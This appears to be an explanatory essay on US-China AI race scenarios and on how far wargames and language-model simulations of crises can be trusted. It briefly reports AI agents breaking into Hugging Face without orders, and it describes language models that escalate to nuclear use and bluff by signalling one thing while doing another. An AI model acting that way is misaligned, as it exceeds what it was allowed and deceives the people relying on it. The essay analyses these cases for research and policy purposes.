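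Distillation differs from the theft in *AI 2027* in ways that affect how a rival might react. It produces only an imitation, but it works through a product the victim sells to the public, so the copier can repeat it with each new version. The victim loses its advantage gradually instead of in a single shocking breach, and no public reprisal comparable to the American one in the story has followed.

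Espionage fears are already affecting the industry. The Straits Times reported that Jensen Huang resigned abruptly as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and described the resignation as part of the friction surrounding the Shenzhen summit. The scandal doesn't establish that China obtained any chip designs or model weights.

Export controls are the main way one state has openly tried to slow the other's AI. They don't fit any of the four responses well, because they do more than improve a government's own position, yet they are public and leave the rival's existing equipment undamaged. China's restrictions on critical minerals, which remained in dispute after Shenzhen, are a similar tool. The mutual obstruction in Root's model therefore has a real counterpart, but it works through licensing rules, which a government can withdraw more easily than it can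 undo a cyberattack.

Sabotage can look like an engineering failure, so the absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Damage could also come from agents acting without orders from any government, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. If similar agents had entered a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government would have had good reason to suspect an American operation.

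### Strikes

Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS and served on Obama's national security staff, has made the most direct public case for planning a strike. He imagines China making a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics, that puts it close to AGI or gets it there first. He argues that the United States should then consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, and he includes preventive strikes before China has AGI.

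At an online event in early September 2026, a week after the report came out, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He compared this with the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and based policy on the science. Agencies would also have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

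Advance planning might make officials less likely to act on a rumour, because they would have already settled on a standard of evidence. They might also discover that no plausible intelligence would meet that standard. CNAS also recommends a way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, which would supply some of the evidence. But the same report warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. In that case, an American president would be choosing a date for a strike with no clear event to justify it.

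William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, objected that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called attacking data centres over what they might be used for in future "the height of recklessness". His objection applies more to carrying out a strike than to studying one, though a leaked study could alarm Beijing.

A Chinese planner could adopt the reasoning behind Stokes's proposal almost unchanged. The United States leads by some months, so China is currently more likely to be the country that sees a rival approaching AGI first. Three weeks after Stokes spoke, Trump and Xi announced the continuing dialogue. Stokes had expected little from their meeting and thought that, at best, both sides would find the talks constructive.

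In March 2026, while it was fighting the United States, Iran struck data centres belonging to Amazon in Bahrain and the Emirates. There is no public evidence that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training a powerful model. The data centres were American-owned and within its reach.

The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, in which Iran strikes a data centre in the Emirates, was right about the type of target and the region. But in the scenario Iran acts out of fear of being left behind in AI, and the theory depends on that motive. The March attack came during a war, and a state already at war needs much less reason to hit a data centre than one that would start a war by doing so. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether China or the United States would strike first over AI. It does show that companies take a risk by building abroad, where an enemy can damage American computing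 power without attacking American soil.

### Which decision points have passed

| Imagined decision point | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China commits to a state-led race and pools its computing power | No public sign, though its leaders could have decided privately |
| Washington loosens or tightens the chip controls | Passed several times, in both directions |
| The two governments open a channel for AI incidents | Agreed, but with no public threshold for using it |
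| The two governments accept inspected limits on AI development | Not reached |
| China decides whether to steal the leading model's weights now or wait | Outsiders can't observe it |
| A state sabotages a rival's training run | No confirmed case, and outsiders might not recognise one |
| China blockades or invades Taiwan because of AI | Has not happened |
| A state strikes data centres to stop a rival's AI programme | Has not happened; Iran's strikes had another motive |

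The decision points that have visibly passed closed off few options. Washington can change its chip rules again, although it can't take back chips China has already bought. Either government can stop answering the incident channel.

The theft of model weights, covert sabotage and a strike would be the hardest choices to undo, and outsiders can reliably see only the strike. Even the government making one of these choices may not know what its rival has already done. An American official considering sabotage in 2027 can't be sure whether China already has the model he wants to protect, and a Chinese official can't be sure whether a failed training run was sabotage or bad luck.

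## How far these exercises can be trusted

Outsiders have never seen a government decide whether to sabotage or strike a rival's AI programme, so researchers can't compare the exercises with real decisions. Nuclear strategists face the same problem, because no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, by the nuclear wargaming specialists Panda and Reddie (2026), explains that strategists have long used wargames to fill this gap.

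### What a game can show

Panda and Reddie think that how and why players made a choice matters as much as the choice itself, particularly if the organisers run the game only once or twice. An organiser might learn which intelligence reports the players ignored, or whether discussing the crisis as a team made them more aggressive. Much of this emerges only when the players explain themselves in the debrief.

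Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe four types of policy game identified by the researcher Elizabeth Bartels. Some draw out experts' beliefs about how a problem works, some change the circumstances to see whether decisions change, some look for new options, and some judge players against a standard. Two Moonshots is mostly the first type. It exposed a disagreement about what AGI means that a written report might have hidden.

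None of the four types of exercise gives the probability of a real event. China invaded Taiwan in about a third of the most recent Intelligence Rising games, but that figure describes what those players did under those rules. Running another hundred games with similar players would make the figure more precise, but it wouldn't show how likely a real invasion is.

An outcome that occurs in a game is still informative, because it shows that some informed people found each step towards it reasonable. The absence of an outcome is weaker evidence. If one group in three would recommend a military strike in the situation that Two Moonshots describes, the chance that none of six groups would do so is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%.

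### The people at the table

Most players came to Intelligence Rising by word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and eight were entirely online. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry a great deal about AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

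Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the players' moves more realistic, but it may also have led players to act out theories of AI races they had already read. In almost every game, somebody championed AI safety, and the facilitators suspect that this sometimes reflected the player's own views. Officials who had never thought about the subject might behave quite differently.

The choice of who plays China matters even more. Wargamers use the term mirror-imaging for the mistake of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. In Intelligence Rising, players representing the Chinese government took AI safety at least as seriously as those representing the US government, and games that China won often carried less risk from unsafe AI. This may have helped make the facilitators more accepting of a Chinese victory. But these results mainly reflect how Western players imagine the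 Chinese government. The facilitators note that a player who feels confident in a role may not be portraying it accurately.

### Starting points and the urge to act

The AI Futures Project's game begins so late in the race that players have mostly hasty or hostile options left. A game like this can make conflict look like the natural response to a buildup, although governments would have had years to respond in other ways.

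Games also encourage players to act. League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, mention this bias in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Players who have set aside an afternoon to manage a crisis rarely want to spend it waiting for better intelligence, though real governments often wait. In RAND's exercises, the facilitator asks the group what the President should do, which makes it awkward to answer "nothing yet."

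### Few witnesses

Most of the evidence on Intelligence Rising comes from the memories of three facilitators, who are similar in age, gender and academic background and regularly told one another about their games. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. For about a quarter of the games, a report the facilitator wrote for the client provides some evidence from the time.

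One remedy would be to have people who did not help design the exercise analyse recordings of it. Panda and Reddie suggest that language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, could help search transcripts for recurring patterns and for moments when a player's stated reason didn't match the decision. Human analysts would then interpret what the models found.

Secrecy can leave an exercise without outside witnesses. Sullivan can't disclose how his Situation Room exercise ended, and the organisers of a 2026 exercise for members of Congress sent reporters out before play began. Lawmakers speak more frankly in private, but the public then has only the organisers' account of what happened. Academic games can protect players while disclosing more. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University promises not to attribute comments to individuals, and researchers who used its game published their data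 and code without the players' private information.

### Experts and language models in one crisis

The most careful comparison of human and machine players is based on that Hoover game. The game involves a crisis between the United States and China, not an AI race, and the researchers varied what the players knew.

The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, the briefing given to players, is set in 2026, with Chinese militia boats harassing an American carrier group near Taiwan. Militia members have fired at an American helicopter. The players take the roles of six senior American officials, and nobody plays China. They must plan for the next seven days using only forces already in the region. The President wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The carrier group's commander asks for permission to use a new AI defence system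 that can fire without human approval.

In the final version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams, and randomly varied what each team heard about the system's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second move, the President has used the system regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire has caused Chinese casualties. Each team then learns, again at random, that China wants either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. For comparison, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams, usually by writing out a discussion among the imaginary players before choosing.

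An earlier version compared the first two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 107 experts in 21 teams. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. With so few human teams, the sample may have been too small to show a difference in some of these cases. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move.

In the same version, the experts' advice changed with what they heard about China's intentions, while the AI system's accuracy and the crew's training made no statistically clear difference. This matters for the AI exercises because their briefings also describe a rival's intentions. Players who hear that Beijing has set a 12-month deadline for AGI already have a strong hint about what China wants.

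The final version also measures how consistent each type of player was between the two moves.

| Players | Probability of aggressive action in move two after aggression in move one | Probability after de-escalation in move one |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The high numbers in the last column are partly due to the script. Even if a team is cautious at first, the President ignores its advice and Chinese militiamen become casualties. GPT-4 comes closest to the experts here, and the newer GPT-4o is further away, so a more recent model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a person.

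The simulated discussions were much less like human ones. The imaginary players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that the players must argue their way to an agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". The researchers also described all the players on some teams as strict pacifists and all the players on others as aggressive sociopaths, but the two kinds of team chose much the same actions.

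A researcher therefore couldn't have used these models to find out how a different set of players would change a game. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold better discussions.

### Two councils and a Chinese team

In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University adapted the Hoover game to put a human council and an AI council through the same crisis. Jaffer and Jones (2024) report the results in *Artificial Instinct*. Nine people with government or national security experience played deputy-level officials, and GPT-4 played the same nine roles on its own. At least six of the humans were fellows or advisers of the institute.

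Unlike the Hoover experiment, this game had a Chinese side. Members of the institute's staff responded to each council separately over three turns of about 40 minutes.

| | Human council | GPT-4 council |
|---|---|---|
| Stranded American destroyer | Reach it, with lethal force if necessary | Act defensively and avoid starting a fight |
| Chinese blockade of trade routes | Threaten to escort merchant ships, then do so | Diplomacy, limited sanctions and better cyberdefence |
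| Chinese embargo and attack on a satellite | Massive sanctions and a warning that attacks on satellites are acts of war | Condemnation, legal options and plans to limit the economic damage |
| Threat to the Kinmen and Matsu islands, which Taiwan holds | Defend only the main island of Taiwan | Prepare for a rapid military response |
| China's final move | Backs down | Seizes the islands and prepares to invade Taiwan |

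The Chinese team backed down against the human council, which had decided not to defend the small islands, but seized them from the GPT-4 council, which was preparing to respond. The players said afterwards that the human council had seemed more willing to fight from the start, and that GPT-4 changed its approach too late to alter this impression. If real leaders judge each other in this way, a government's early conduct in an AI race could matter more than its later warnings.

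But several features of the game weaken that conclusion. The Chinese players were Americans, so their idea of what would impress Beijing may reflect American assumptions. They also weren't fully separated from the human council's meetings, so they could have picked up its resolve from conversation instead of from its moves, and they had no such meetings to observe on the other side. The institute also ran the game only once.

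GPT-4 also failed to complete many of the questionnaires that recorded each official's views. In the first turn it ranked the goals of only four of its nine officials, and the organisers decided not to ask again. In the third turn they forgot to give it the individual questionnaires.

The game was more convincing as a way to find options that people had overlooked. GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian preparations and a campaign to explain American policy to the public. The human players said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if an aide had raised them. Unlike GPT-4, the human players recalled the 1980s, when American warships escorted tankers through the Persian Gulf.

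GPT-4 was more cautious than the experts at George Mason, while in the Hoover experiment the simulated teams were initially more willing to escalate. The two games asked for decisions in different ways, and at George Mason GPT-4 had no profiles of the people it stood in for. Neither result is good evidence about how AI models generally behave in crises.

### Is it the player or the game that escalates?

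The US military tried replacing human players with computer models during the Cold War. According to Lamparth and colleagues, who cite the historian John Emery, play became more "rational" and the use of nuclear weapons in the games rose.

Language models have produced similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, summarises an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five models played eight countries through a 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 set actions, ranging from negotiation to war. All of them escalated at first, whatever the starting situation, and none de-escalated as the crisis went on. They also tended to enter arms races.

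In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with both sides choosing at the same time. Each model could bluff by signaling one thing and doing another. Panda and Reddie report that tactical nuclear weapons were fired in 20 of the 21 games.

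Panda and Reddie think the training text partly explains how the models behave in these games. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public statements, because deterrence depends on appearing willing. Officials express more doubt in private, but those discussions rarely end up in the training text. Panda and Reddie also consider it a category error to treat games played only by models as wargames, since such games are evidence about the models and not about people.

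League and Dawson suspect instead that the rules of the exercises cause the escalation. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. When the models set their own goals, the two sides avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. Finally, they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis went nuclear.

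One study whose results differed from Payne's covered only three cases, with a few runs each, and reports that the reason for the difference is uncertain. It left goals open and also let the models write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. It proposes a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model, changing the goals and the menu separately.

If League and Dawson are right about goals, the problem extends beyond language models. The designers of Intelligence Rising could run it with and without its victory conditions to see whether people respond as League and Dawson's models did. Until they do, it's unclear how many of the game's late attacks come from fear of a rival's AI and how many from players' wish to win.

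Models make such tests quick, because a researcher can run hundreds of games in hours. But every copy of a model has the same biases, so running more games doesn't remove them. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Human groups vary, so averaging over many of them removes at least some of their quirks.

League and Dawson also found that models copied history. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. There is no past AGI crisis for a model to copy, but it could fall back on the Cold War or on published stories about AI races. If an experiment produced mutual sabotage, the model might only be repeating *Superintelligence Strategy*.

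The two sides disagree less than their articles suggest. Panda and Reddie want models to write scenarios, help the referees and suggest how an adversary might reply, while people make the decisions. League and Dawson agree, but think AI players are also worth studying because officials may soon take AI advice in real crises. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, both governments came to depend on AI advisers.

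Both camps need human results for comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a bargaining game about Greenland played by eight models, but it has no such baseline. It recommends, as the best next step, having policy students or experts play the same roles with the same eight possible actions.

### An agent that plays Beijing

In CSIS's Red Kraken exercise, an AI agent played Beijing against members of Congress and aimed to delay the American military response to a crisis over Taiwan.

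Each side spread a limited number of tokens across ten targets. Five were parts of the transport system, such as ports and railways, and the other five involved the AI and software that increasingly run it. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. There were three moves:

- The Americans spread their defences widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days.
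- The Americans protected the main transport hubs, and the agent attacked the ports again along with commercial logistics services.
- The Americans kept defending a broad front, and the agent turned to undefended AI logistics software.

Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding of CSIS conclude that the exercise showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. They want Congress to test draft laws against such agents.

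However, the rules explain much of what the agent did. If each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target, an attacker who puts five on each of four targets wins all four. Almost any competent attacker, Chinese or not, would concentrate its tokens on weakly defended targets.

Jensen and Harding also note that the agent's moves resembled real Chinese hacking campaigns. But CSIS had trained it on such campaigns, so we should expect some resemblance. A stronger test would keep some operations out of the training material and check whether the agent could predict them. CSIS could also have Chinese-speaking specialists on the People's Liberation Army play the same game without knowing the agent's choices.

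The language an agent works in may matter too. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which found that models give answers more favourable to the government of a country with strong press controls when prompted in that country's language. An agent that plays Beijing in English could therefore behave differently from one that plays it in Chinese, though nobody yet knows whether the language affects strategic choices.

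The scenario wasn't a forecast either. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* notes that American intelligence agencies had judged earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. The exercise usefully showed legislators that they couldn't defend everything at once, but it is weak evidence about what Beijing would do in that crisis.

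### The record of earlier games

The SIGMA games on Vietnam are the best-known case of a political wargame that anticipated events. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's wargaming office ran them in the Pentagon during the 1960s. In the 1964 games, American officials, including some of President Johnson's advisers on the war, played both Washington and Hanoi. In play, the American side bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Hanoi sent more men south instead of giving in, and the American side was drawn towards a ground war.

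In March 1965, the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and landed Marines in the South. By 1968 it had more than 500,000 troops there.

The games were right about Hanoi even though Americans played its side, so mirror-imaging doesn't ruin every game. But those players could draw on Hanoi's long war against France, which had shown how much Hanoi would endure. Nobody has comparable evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to an American AGI.

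SIGMA also shows that a good game may not change policy. Senior officials took part, saw the plan fail and adopted something close to it anyway. Something similar happened with Desert Crossing, a 1999 US Central Command exercise on what would follow the fall of Saddam Hussein. Participants warned that removing him might not bring stability and that rival groups could fight for power. Anthony Zinni, who led the command at the time, later complained that the planners of the 2003 invasion had neglected the exercise.

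These two cases are good arguments for using a game to find the weakest assumption in a plan. They don't show how often games are right, because people remember the ones that events confirmed. Many others are still classified or have been forgotten, and nobody has a full list to calculate a success rate from.

Among the AI exercises, Intelligence Rising is old enough to compare with later events. The fast AI progress it assumed has held up well, but its designers were less accurate about who would lead. Players ran giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, yet start-ups went on to build many of the leading systems. Microsoft was included mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the designers assumed that the partnership would last. They also found it hard to represent companies that release their models openly, such as Meta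 and Mistral.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts, but mostly those about the speed of AI progress. Its claims about how Beijing and Washington would treat each other are harder to grade because many of their moves would be secret.
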